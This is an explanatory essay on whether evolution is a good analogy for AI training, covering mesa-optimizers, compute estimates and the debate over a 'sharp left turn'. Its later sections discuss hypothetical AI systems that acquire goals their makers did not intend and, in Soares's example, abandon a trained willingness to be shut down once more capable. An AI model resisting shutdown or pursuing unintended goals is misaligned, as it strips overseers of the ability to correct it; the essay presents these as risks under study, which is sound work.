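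In Hubinger and colleagues' biological example, natural selection is the base optimizer. Human brains are mesa-optimizers because they search for plans, whereas plants only follow responses that worked for their ancestors. The brains' goals can differ from the genetic success that selection favoured. Like gradient descent, selection finds a working system without anyone specifying how it works inside. This is an important similarity, but gradient descent adjusts the weights themselves, while selection adjusts only a genome. Hubinger and colleagues call their example an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

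Byrnes compares the genome to source code, a lifetime of learning to training, and evolution to engineers. The comparison fits the small size of the genome, because training code is also tiny compared with what the finished system knows. But unlike selection, engineers can plan ahead, test one component by itself and borrow an idea from an unrelated design. The comparison is also inaccurate after training, because companies usually fix a model's weights before they release it, whereas people keep learning until they die.

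Zador thinks training a neural network corresponds to both evolution and learning within a lifetime. An animal's behaviour is shaped by its own experience and, through natural selection, by that of its ancestors. A network that starts from random weights has no ancestors, so it has to get everything from its training data. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on labelled examples. This is a good reason not to compare a model's data with a child's experience alone. But treating evolution and learning as one process doesn't help an engineer decide what to build into a learner and what to leave to training.

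A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Companies then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. Nobody knows how to rerun evolution, but engineers can make a network imitate what people have written. Karpathy says the resulting models are more like ghosts than animals.

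Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a network picks up facts and also develops general circuits for solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks models rely on too heavily, and keep the circuits.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, denies that pretraining is a good starting point. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that ordinary life never supplies examples of the right action. A model trained on text learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, so in his view it has no ground truth for testing what it has learned. His claim about animals is too strong, since young songbirds learn from a tutor's song and children copy even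 the useless parts of what adults do. He is right that squirrels learn a great deal without being taught, and that pretraining has no close counterpart in their lives. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | What the search changes | What it carries forward | Learning during use |
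|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, for comparison | Natural selection | Genomes | A genome, without what the parents learned | Continues for life |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Training | Weights | All the weights | Only inside the fixed network |
| Byrnes | Engineering | Source code | Code, test results and ideas | Should continue, as in people |
| Zador | Training, which also covers lifetime learning | Weights | Most or all of the weights, if engineers reuse them | Usually stops |
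| Karpathy | Pretraining | Weights | All the weights, with the knowledge in them | In the model's working memory |

The processes also gain very different amounts of information per step. Estimates for natural selection run from about one bit per generation to a generous 600, for the whole genome. Patel worked out a figure for a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens:

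(70 × 10^9 weights × 16 bits) / (15 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

One training step can process several million tokens. With four million, the limit is about 300,000 bits per step, and a step takes seconds instead of a human generation. The true amount is probably lower, because a network may not fully use the 16 bits in each weight.

The finished weights take up 140 gigabytes, about 1,700 times as much as the functional part of the human genome. Zador makes a similar point about transfer learning, in which engineers start a network on a new task with the weights it learned on an old one. The network keeps nearly everything it learned, whereas an animal inherits only what its genome can hold. Pretraining resembles evolution in providing a starting point, but that starting point contains far more detail than the one a genome provides.

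### Three conditions and five cases

These mappings matter most when people use them to predict how AGI will arrive. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues against the prediction that an automated search will find AGI much as evolution found the human brain. He says the analogy holds only if development meets three conditions:

1. **Outer and inner:** people run an automated search, the outer algorithm, which finds another algorithm, the inner one.
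2. **Outer as lead designer:** the search works out how the inner algorithm operates, instead of tuning a few settings in a design that people understand.
3. **Inner as AGI:** the inner algorithm is intelligent without the search running. A person who hears a hard question doesn't have to wait for descendants who can answer it.

Byrnes can easily imagine an AGI that meets two of these conditions, but he doubts any will meet all three. He then distinguishes five ways a system might come to understand the world.

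| Case | How the system gets its knowledge | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A learning algorithm keeps changing the system during use, as in a human lifetime | Very plausible, but not like evolution |
| 2 | A search finds a learner, which starts again without knowledge after every change, as in human evolution | Too slow |
| 3 | As in case 2, but knowledge passes from one version of the learner to the next | People would have to design how the system stores knowledge |
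| 4 | People write the starting knowledge, and the learner extends it | People would again design too much |
| 5 | A search produces a system that already has knowledge and can extend it without limit | Unlikely, but the best chance for the analogy |

Byrnes argues that case 2 would take too long. A human brain takes years to build up common sense, and he guesses that each training episode (one complete run of the learner) would take an early AGI weeks or months, perhaps more than a year. Programmers would look at the results, form hypotheses and run small tests rather than wait for a blind search to make one change per episode.

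If each episode takes a month, a ten-year search has time for 120 rounds. If each round trained 1,000 versions in parallel and kept only the best, it would supply at most log₂(1,000), or about ten, bits of information, and the whole search would supply at most about 1,200. That is more than the "dozens of bits" Byrnes allows, but the search would require 120,000 full training runs, and 1,200 bits is very little for designing a learner from nothing.

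Byrnes raised two objections to case 5. A search that rewards a system for answering questions about biology may produce one that already knows biology, and the more it knows at the start, the less pressure it is under to learn. Evolution avoided this because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Case 5 would also require solving the same problem twice, since both the outer and the inner algorithm would have to be able to build an understanding of the world. Byrnes expected programmers to succeed with the outer algorithm and then simply keep it running during use, which is case 1.

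### Can a search invent a learning rule?

Byrnes also argues from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but didn't breed flying machines over many generations. He adds that people, not automated searches, invented every well-known learning algorithm. In his view, automated design suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as image classifiers. An image classifier runs thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes of trucks. He thinks people should design learning algorithms because these take a lot of computation to run and rest on a few simple principles.

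Exceptions already existed when he wrote this in 2021. The year before, Esteban Real, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google had published AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary search that began with empty programs and changed them by adding, removing or altering basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part for setting up its memory, one for making predictions and one for learning. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several refinements that people had invented. But the tasks were very simple, and the results did not replace the usual methods.

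Also in 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al.) used a search to find a complete rule for reinforcement learning, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The search ran only in toy environments, but the rule also worked to some extent in Atari video games. The result did not transform the field, and Byrnes's generalisation looked sound in 2022, when *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that attempts to discover such rules with little built-in structure had not yet succeeded, and searched within a family of rules that people already understood.

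The best evidence against it is a rule called DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* (2025). Many agents each played in their own environment, choosing moves and also making predictions that the researchers had given no meaning. A separate meta-network used the agents' predictions and rewards to determine how each agent should change. It started with random weights, so its instructions were useless at first. The researchers measured how well the agents did after following them, calculated how to adjust the meta-network so that agents would do better, and repeated the process.

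A rule found with 57 Atari games matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks, and it could train new agents in games not used in the search. Adding more varied environments to the search improved the rule, a result *AI that develops its own algorithms* (Lehman, 2025) also highlights. The researchers found that some of the meaningless-looking predictions anticipated large rewards, while others anticipated how undecided the agent would be about its next moves. They had to study the rule to learn this, much as Byrnes imagined people puzzling over how a product of search worked.

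This is a small example of case 2, because an outer search found a learning rule that agents then used to learn from scratch. Byrnes's argument about time didn't apply to the search because games are fast, many agents ran at once, and the researchers could calculate improvements from short stretches of learning. People still chose the agents' architecture, the information the rule received, and the use of gradient descent to apply it. The search therefore designed much more than a few settings, but much less than evolution did. The same method may not work for a learner that takes months to evaluate.

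Newer searches use language models to write candidate learning rules. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model alters and combines programs that each contain a complete learning rule. The search excluded the standard mechanisms so that the model could not copy a textbook method. After their settings were tuned, the best rules were competitive on several simulated control tasks. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares this approach with evolving a rule inside an opaque network. *OPTScientist* (2026) applies teams of AI agents to the rules that turn errors into weight changes during pretraining.

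In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to find Lion, a learning rule that the company then used in its search advertising system. The evolutionary search started from a good human-written rule, and people simplified the program it produced. Byrnes was wrong that learning rules are a bad fit for automated design, but he was right about the main route to today's systems, because the published methods for training large language models are still mostly human inventions.

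### The cost of a black box

Finally, Byrnes expected a human-designed AGI to run faster than one found by search, possibly by orders of magnitude. A neural network can in principle carry out any algorithm, but its hardware will run that algorithm as a long series of matrix multiplications. If a task requires sorting a list, the search may produce a network that sorts using those multiplications, which would be far slower than ordinary sorting code. An engineer who knew that the system had to sort lists would write the sorting code and let the chip run it directly.

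The argument assumes that the search produces weights. But when a language model proposes changes to source code, the search produces a program that people can read and a compiler can speed up. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system of this kind, found a faster way to perform one of the matrix calculations used to train the company's Gemini models.

Trained networks can also avoid this inefficiency during use. An AI agent that has to sort a million records can write a short program and run it. The network still does its own reasoning by matrix multiplication, and some of that may be very wasteful, but such systems have become useful anyway. Byrnes's point is strongest for operations that happen too often, or too deep inside the network, to hand over to a separate program.

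### Learning without changing the weights

In 2021 Byrnes doubted that GPT-N, some later version of OpenAI's GPT-3, would lead to AGI. If it did, he expected that to happen through case 1, with the weights continuing to change during use, rather than through case 5. Developments since then fit case 5 better than he expected.

The main reason is in-context learning, in which a trained model uses new information in its input without changing its weights. A model that reads the manual for an unfamiliar programming language can write a program in it straight away. In terms of the three conditions, gradient descent is the outer algorithm, and the inner algorithm it produced can learn by itself. Byrnes knew GPT-3 had this ability but thought it too limited, partly because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window).

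To find out what leads a network to learn during use when it could memorise the answers in training, Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. The networks learned to use the examples in a sequence when there were many rare characters and the same ones tended to recur within a sequence. When there were only a few common characters, the networks memorised the answers. When a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words in ordinary language, one network could do both.

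The competition Byrnes described is real, though. Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning could appear and then fade with further training, as memorised answers took over. A penalty on large weights, which is a little like the limit a small genome puts on inherited knowledge, helped preserve in-context learning. Real-world text probably also helps, because a new novel or a company's private code contains names and relationships that a model could not have already memorised.

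The second solution to the problem doesn't seem to need a separate lucky accident either. Karpathy describes research in which a network received pairs of numbers that lay on a line and had to complete the next pair. Its layers appeared to carry out something close to gradient descent. If that also happens in large models, which nobody has established, then training a network by gradient descent can produce a rough version of gradient descent inside it.

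A model can access what it reads during use much more easily than what it read in training. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. Patel estimates that the Llama model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, 35 million times the 0.07 bits its weights store for each training token. This comparison exaggerates how much the model learns from context, because most of the 320 kilobytes are the network's own calculations about the token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits of new information.

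Agents have extended this kind of learning over much longer periods. They write plans, code and test results to files and reread them later, so their working knowledge doesn't all have to fit in the context window. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that took a person about four minutes, and the length of task that AI systems can complete has since been doubling roughly every four months. By September 2026, OpenAI had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

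Byrnes compared a person whose brain had stopped changing to an amnesiac. An agent with fixed weights is in a similar position, but it can keep notes, and these have been enough for days of skilled work. They may not be enough for years of it. A person who practises a craft improves in ways that are hard to write down, while an agent that reads its notes still has the abilities it had on release. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. If such systems overtake models with fixed weights, Byrnes's preference for case 1 will look much better.

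Zador's forecast has also had mixed results. He argued in 2019 that AI should aim for the intelligence of a mouse first, because evolution took far longer to produce a mouse than to get from a mouse to a human. Language models learned to do research tasks without first having anything like a mouse's intelligence. This was possible because people had already written down so much of what they know, which supports Karpathy's distinction between ghosts and animals.

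### When the engineer is also a program

In Byrnes's mapping, human engineers play the role of natural selection. That was a clear distinction in 2021, but AI systems now do part of the engineering. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers work. The Next Web describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

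Most of this work still fits Byrnes's picture. OpenAI's system works under human direction, and helping with an experiment is different from inventing the principle behind a new learner. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system designed its successor, an automated process would be the lead designer, and Byrnes's second condition could hold without any blind search.

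This outer loop would differ from evolution because an AI that does research can work out why the last experiment failed, change many things at once and abandon a design before building it. It also passes on what it has learned, which almost never happens in natural selection. The AI it builds can become the next researcher, so an improvement in the inner algorithm speeds up the outer one. The closest parallel in biology is the feedback between culture and brain evolution.

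People might understand such a design better than they understand the brain, because the AI would write it as code with explanations, or they might understand very little of it because nobody had time to read it. We can't tell from the mapping alone which would happen.

### Counting the operations

The choice of mapping has the largest numerical effect on estimates of how much computing AGI requires. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used six "biological anchors", amounts of computing suggested by facts about brains and evolution. The lowest and highest anchors come from the two loops.

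Lifetime: 10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Evolution: 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

The lifetime figure multiplies a rough estimate of the brain's computing power by about 30 years. The evolution figure adds up the activity of all nervous systems over several hundred million years. Most of the animals are tiny, so the average is only 10,000 operations per second per animal. Both figures are very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, whose work supplied the brain estimate, thought anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second was reasonable, and that range alone means the lifetime figure could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 operations.

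If engineers do evolution's work, as in Byrnes's mapping, training only has to match the computation of one human lifetime. If training has to repeat evolution, it needs 10^17 times as much computation. Cotra thought neither extreme very likely, giving 5 percent of the weight in her forecast to the lifetime anchor and 10 percent to the evolution anchor. Her other anchors fell in between.

The largest training runs passed 10^24 operations in about 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 human lifetimes' worth of computation. Developers rarely publish these figures, but the largest runs of late 2026 have probably passed 10^27. That is one part in 100 trillion of the evolution figure. Even if the largest run grew fourfold every year, it would take more than 20 years to close the gap.

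AI systems that do days of research work, built with around 10^27 operations, show that engineers can produce abilities of this kind with far less computation than the estimate for evolution. That estimate was always the more doubtful one, because natural selection acted mostly on traits other than intelligence, and most of the animals counted were little more than worms. The systems also show that 10^24 operations were not enough with the learning rules of 2022. On Byrnes's mapping, the natural explanation is that the brain's learning algorithm uses computation more efficiently than ours do, although the estimate for the brain could also be too low.

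Under Karpathy's mapping, neither figure is a good guide, because pretraining copies from text what evolution, culture and millions of individual lifetimes have already worked out. Copying an answer can take far less computation than finding it.

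## Does the human case predict a sudden jump in AI ability, or AI goals its makers did not intend?

People who worry about advanced AI draw two predictions from human evolution. The first is that AI ability might suddenly grow faster than training alone would produce, because human ability grew much faster than natural selection could redesign the brain. The second is that a trained AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, because selection favoured traits that spread people's genes, yet people use contraception. The predictions rest on different facts, and either could be right without the other.

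### The sharp left turn

The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares expects some AI system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having been selected for skill at rocket engineering. He expects the system's alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers want, to fail at the same time.

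His reason is that training affects abilities and goals differently. Many different tasks teach the same general lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. Those lessons are useful whatever a system's goals are, so training tends to make systems more generally competent. Nothing comparable pushes their goals towards their makers' goals. Suppose a company trains an AI to let its operators remove it from video games. Once the AI is much more capable, it may work out that being shut down would stop it achieving almost anything, and it may then abandon the trained habit.

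Soares takes the human species as evidence that ability can jump. With machines, people fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry far more weight. People built these machines without understanding or rewriting their own brains, so an AI's ability could also jump without the AI redesigning itself.

Good behaviour in today's systems would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that a much cleverer chimpanzee would be more willing to eat only to spread its genes rather than out of hunger. He admits that people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. His argument therefore depends heavily on the human precedent.

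### What animals lose when they die

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human jump had a specific cause which AI development lacks. Quintin Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. His argument has four steps:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning disappears when they die.
2. Brains learn far faster than selection changes genes, so each generation throws away a great deal.
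3. Human culture saved part of what each generation had learned. Knowledge could then build up quickly, even though brains hardly changed.
4. AI training never had this problem. It changes the network itself, and the company keeps the network, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning for a future AI to unlock.

Pope supports the third step with a rough calculation. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what people learn:

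Updates per generation: 2 per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion

Updates preserved: 1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

Selection takes one step per generation, so he concludes that culture moves about 100,000 times as fast. This comparison treats one update to a brain as equal to a whole generation of selection, which is doubtful. Selection adds about 600 bits per generation on the most generous estimate, so if each preserved update were worth one bit, culture would be only 200 times as fast. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because that is still a large difference.

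Companies train many new models from random weights, which resembles the loss of an animal's learning when it dies. But each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only 11 percent as much as the newest. Passing on everything they had learned would therefore help the newest model much less than culture helped humans.

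Pope thinks that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it around a billion times as much optimisation as that process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this obviously reckless.

Newer models work through hard problems in long written chains of reasoning, and one reader asked whether these chains already meet Pope's conditions. Another reader replied that a chain of reasoning differs from an animal's life in two ways. Training can adjust a model in response to what it wrote, whereas selection can't record an animal's experiences in its genes. The model also starts each problem with what it learned in training, including much about what people value.

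Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could gather their own training data. He expects either to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks researchers can study both in advance. He also listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that no advance would badly disrupt any of the techniques. That is some comfort about ordinary engineering progress, but Soares's warning is about an advance unlike the ones on the list.

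### Did animals already have culture?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that animals pass on a lot without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, hormones in the womb affect how they develop, and beavers inherit dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when they perform an action and when they watch another monkey perform it. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and Kulveit argues that they could help parents pass a lot of information to their young. If so, the lack of a way to pass on information can't explain why monkeys never built up technology.

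The mirror neurons are weaker evidence than Kulveit suggests. Other apes copy actions much less faithfully than children do, so a brain that responds to others' movements is evidently not enough for faithful copying. Kulveit's more general point is harder to answer. Passing on knowledge is so useful that we would expect selection to have improved it wherever it could, so Pope has to explain why such a large gain was still available when humans evolved.

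Kulveit suggests that culture may have mattered because it started a second evolutionary search, among ideas, which found fire, language and trade. He imagines a world where reciting one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes a person 50 percent fitter. Our ancestors in that world might have been able to teach the spell for a million years before anyone knew it. Once somebody stumbled on it, ability would jump with no change in how much people could pass on. An AI might make a similar discovery.

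It is hard to tell which story is right by studying modern humans, because their genes have been adapting to culture for perhaps 10,000 generations. Children are unusually good at learning what adults know, but this may be a result of culture rather than its original cause, just as a chihuahua's loyalty is a result of domestication.

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, replied that without symbolic language none of the animal channels could carry much general knowledge. Kulveit answered that this supported his own argument, since language is the sort of invention that might appear suddenly and make many others possible.

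Pope's explanation works well for the last 50,000 years, when technology changed enormously and brains barely did. It explains the beginning of the process less well, because nobody knows how human language arose or how large a change it required. His essay gives a likely reason for the jump, but that isn't enough to support his conclusion. If the mechanism is only partly understood, nobody can be sure that AI development lacks it.

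### How much can one species prove?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Pope's own examples of fast progress closely resemble culture. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he compares AI systems that help to train AI systems with people who work out how to teach people. If an AI could do a researcher's job, companies could run many fast copies of it. He expects this to compress progress into years and then months, whereas industrial civilisation took centuries and farming took millennia. Pope answered that fast progress counts as a sharp left turn only if AI also suddenly becomes more general and existing alignment methods fail.

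To test the claim that evolution provides "no evidence", Mowshowitz also imagines that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people had consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that everyone would then be less worried about AI, so what did happen must be at least some reason for worry.

Pope's answer uses Bayes's rule, which describes how much an observation should change the odds of a hypothesis. The hypothesis here is that optimisation processes have a general tendency to produce sudden jumps:

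New odds = old odds × P(human jump | tendency) / P(human jump | no tendency)

Pope thinks culture made the human jump almost certain whether or not the tendency exists. If he is right, the jump doesn't change the odds that the tendency exists. He says Mowshowitz's alternative history is close to impossible.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the human jump was almost certain to happen even without a general tendency. If the chance were only 50 percent, the ratio would be two, and odds of 1 to 20 would become 1 to 10. Kulveit's doubts about what happened are a good reason to put the probability below one, but not to make it very low, so on these terms the human case supports Soares only modestly.

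### Progress without a teacher

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. But his *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) argues that Pope explained only part of human progress. People produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on them without any obvious limit. Pope's account of culture mostly covers the sharing, and language models already share information very easily.

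Byrnes asks the reader to imagine mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They can learn this way because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and this judgment improves with practice.

AI systems can learn in a similar way when something else judges their results. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof-checking program determines whether a proof is valid. Nothing comparable exists for philosophy, military strategy or running a company. In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available systems could not do all three things to any great extent, mainly because what they worked out in one conversation did not permanently change what they knew.

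Byrnes distinguishes this kind of continual learning from two better-known sources of progress, larger training runs and AI systems that do AI research. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them larger brains or a better training method. The human equivalent of AI research by AI would be early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which they didn't do. If he is right, forecasts based on trends in computing might miss a jump caused by continual learning.

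AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this is not a clean test, because proof checkers can evaluate the proofs for them. The notes that agents keep are closer to what Byrnes described, although the models' weights stay fixed. So far, progress has come through a series of models rather than in one jump. That roughly fits his forecast that the transition would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

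This dispute depends partly on whether the brain learns from scratch. If it mostly does, nearly everything an adult can do is learned and then lost at death, so passing knowledge on through culture preserved more, and Pope's explanation becomes more plausible. In that case, humans made the jump by accumulating knowledge with an old brain design, which is poor evidence that a search over designs will suddenly produce new abilities. It is better evidence for Byrnes's concern about a learner that can keep building on its own conclusions. If selection instead built important new abilities into the brain within the last few hundred thousand years, such as a system for grammar, then evolution itself produced a jump, and Soares's comparison with training is closer.

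### You don't get what you train for

The best-known statement of the prediction about goals is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* says the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution to warn against hoping to get a friendly AI by repeatedly selecting systems that behave in a friendly way.

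Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes through its own offspring and its relatives. But it produced people who enjoy sweet food, sex and company, rather than people who care about fitness as such. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explains that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but began to lead people to eat badly once they had invented Oreos and Doritos. Improved technology had turned a small mismatch between what people enjoy and what helps their fitness into a large one.

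The results are also hard to predict. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who knows that human taste evolved to seek energy. The alien might expect people to love bear fat with honey and salt, and would probably not think of ice cream. The economist Robin Hanson, who disagrees with the book, cites two of its other examples in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025): sex with contraception, and sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar but supplies almost no energy.

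Training an AI also rewards behaviour without directly setting the goals behind it. A system could therefore acquire a goal that leads to helpful behaviour during training but different behaviour once the system has more options.

### Which process trained people's goals?

Pope thinks AI training should be compared to the learning people do within their lifetimes, not to evolution. People get their values from that learning, and it resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does. In an earlier essay, he guessed that human learning should supply about 60 percent of the evidence on this question and human evolution about 4 percent. He later gave more weight to experiments on AI itself.

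On this view, a child born today learns from scratch in today's world, with old reward circuits and new food. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, not as one learner trained in the Stone Age and then moved to the modern world. People like ice cream because eating it triggers the reward their brains actually learn from, so their taste for it isn't an example of a learner turning away from its reward.

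He adds that selection could not have made people care about fitness. Our ancestors had no concept of it, so none of them could have valued it more than others did, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. AI systems learn about human wishes from the text they train on, so their trainers don't face this obstacle.

A reader drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same facts, suggesting that selection may have produced workable goals only because it ended up with ones that were easy to instil and had millions of attempts in which no single failure was a disaster. Mowshowitz argues that if a system's values depend on the details of its data and training, companies that keep changing both should not assume that the next system will share the last one's values.

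Pope's objection is a strong argument against using contraception to estimate how often AI training will go wrong. The underlying worry remains, because an AI could have a concept of what people want without having the goal of bringing it about. Our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness, but many people today understand it and still don't organise their lives around it.

### Is fitness a goal or a measurement?

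In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that fitness was never the target of selection. When soot darkened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths, because birds ate more of the pale ones, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, selection favoured pale moths again and they recovered.

Sotala illustrates the point with the example of a breeder who starts with 100 moths and lets the palest ones reproduce. Each copy of the gene variant for a pale colour leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the variants' fitness. The breeder was selecting for colour, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

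Selection can reverse direction even when the physical environment stays the same. Bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again.

Sotala thinks people still want most of what selection favoured, including sex, children and their children's safety. People limited their families long before contraception, sometimes by infanticide, so contraception did not suddenly break the link between sex and family size. Foragers have also tended to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Small modern families may reflect an old preference responding to new conditions. On this argument, an AI trained towards one constant goal should pursue it more reliably than people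 pursue fitness.

Defenders of the analogy replied that the colour spreading among the moths at any time was the one that helped them survive and reproduce, so reproduction is a sensible description of what selection favoured throughout. They also pointed out that the argument never required people's drives to change. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are old, yet they led people to eradicate smallpox, which no earlier generation could have attempted. An AI could likewise keep the drives it had in testing and act on them in ways no tester had seen.

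Sotala accepts that a system's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount when its circumstances change. He rejects the stronger claim that evolution shows the behaviour will become unrecognisable, and the record of human drives supports him on this point. His hope for AI is less well supported, because companies don't train for one constant goal. They reward answers that people like, code that passes its tests and refusals of dangerous requests, and these goals can conflict.

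### Eight billion people

Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that the human case is an example of successful alignment. There are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so by the standard of copying genes, he considers human intelligence an enormous success. He compares complaining about condoms to criticising one part of a machine that works superbly. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by animals such as dinosaurs or whales that had died out this way.

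A commenter on the essay, TekhneMakre, replied that selection favours a gene's share of the next generation, not large numbers. If a gene makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less, the gene will spread, even if it eventually drives the species to extinction. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear. People often knowingly pass up chances to increase their genes' share.

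Cannell answered that the exact measure makes little difference. The feared outcome with AI is human extinction, which would score zero on any measure of human interests, and humans have not scored zero on any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. This shows that imperfect goals don't always destroy what the process was selecting for.

The absence of ruins left by other species is much weaker evidence. As far as anyone knows, no other species ever built cities, so none could have failed at that stage. Humans have had modern contraception for only a few generations, and most countries already have birth rates below the level that keeps a population stable. Groups that have more children may become a larger share of the population, which would correct the trend over evolutionary time, but technology is changing much faster.

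### A programmer in evolution's place

Byrnes tries to keep what is useful in the analogy by replacing evolution with an engineer. He imagines a minor goddess called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to be good at spreading their genes. She can't install that goal directly, so she builds a learning algorithm and adds inborn drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests her humans in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

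Ev is like programmers who write an AI's learning algorithm and rewards but not the ideas it will acquire. When she returns, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the design of a tattoo. Others take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She added a drive to explore so that people would get to know their surroundings, and some now satisfy it at home by exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Each drive still works, but people have invented options that her tests never included.

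This version avoids Pope's main objection, since the learning takes place within lifetimes and Ev chooses the rewards. It also avoids Cannell's question about whether humans count as a success, because Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised if people replaced their DNA with a different molecule. She might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. But Byrnes invented Ev, so her surprise depends on how far ahead he lets her think. He replies that ice cream and video games look predictable only in hindsight.

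AI companies also don't have to be absent for 100,000 years, as Ev was. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if careful breeders had selected people for friendliness at every stage, people might well have stayed friendly even as their abilities grew far beyond those of present humans. Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that an AI's goals should extend to new situations more easily than its abilities do, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Byrnes says, as an example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is quite sure he is against making one.

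A commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* added that AI systems get a far more detailed account of what people want than Ev's handful of drives. They train on court judgments, books of philosophy and, in some cases, a written specification of how they should behave. Byrnes accepts that engineers have better tools than Ev. But he doubts that tests before release can reveal what goals a system will have once it develops new ideas, and he expects human supervisors to fall behind once systems can make progress on their own. Whether that happens depends on decisions companies have yet to make, and the human case can't settle it because nobody was supervising humans as their abilities grew.

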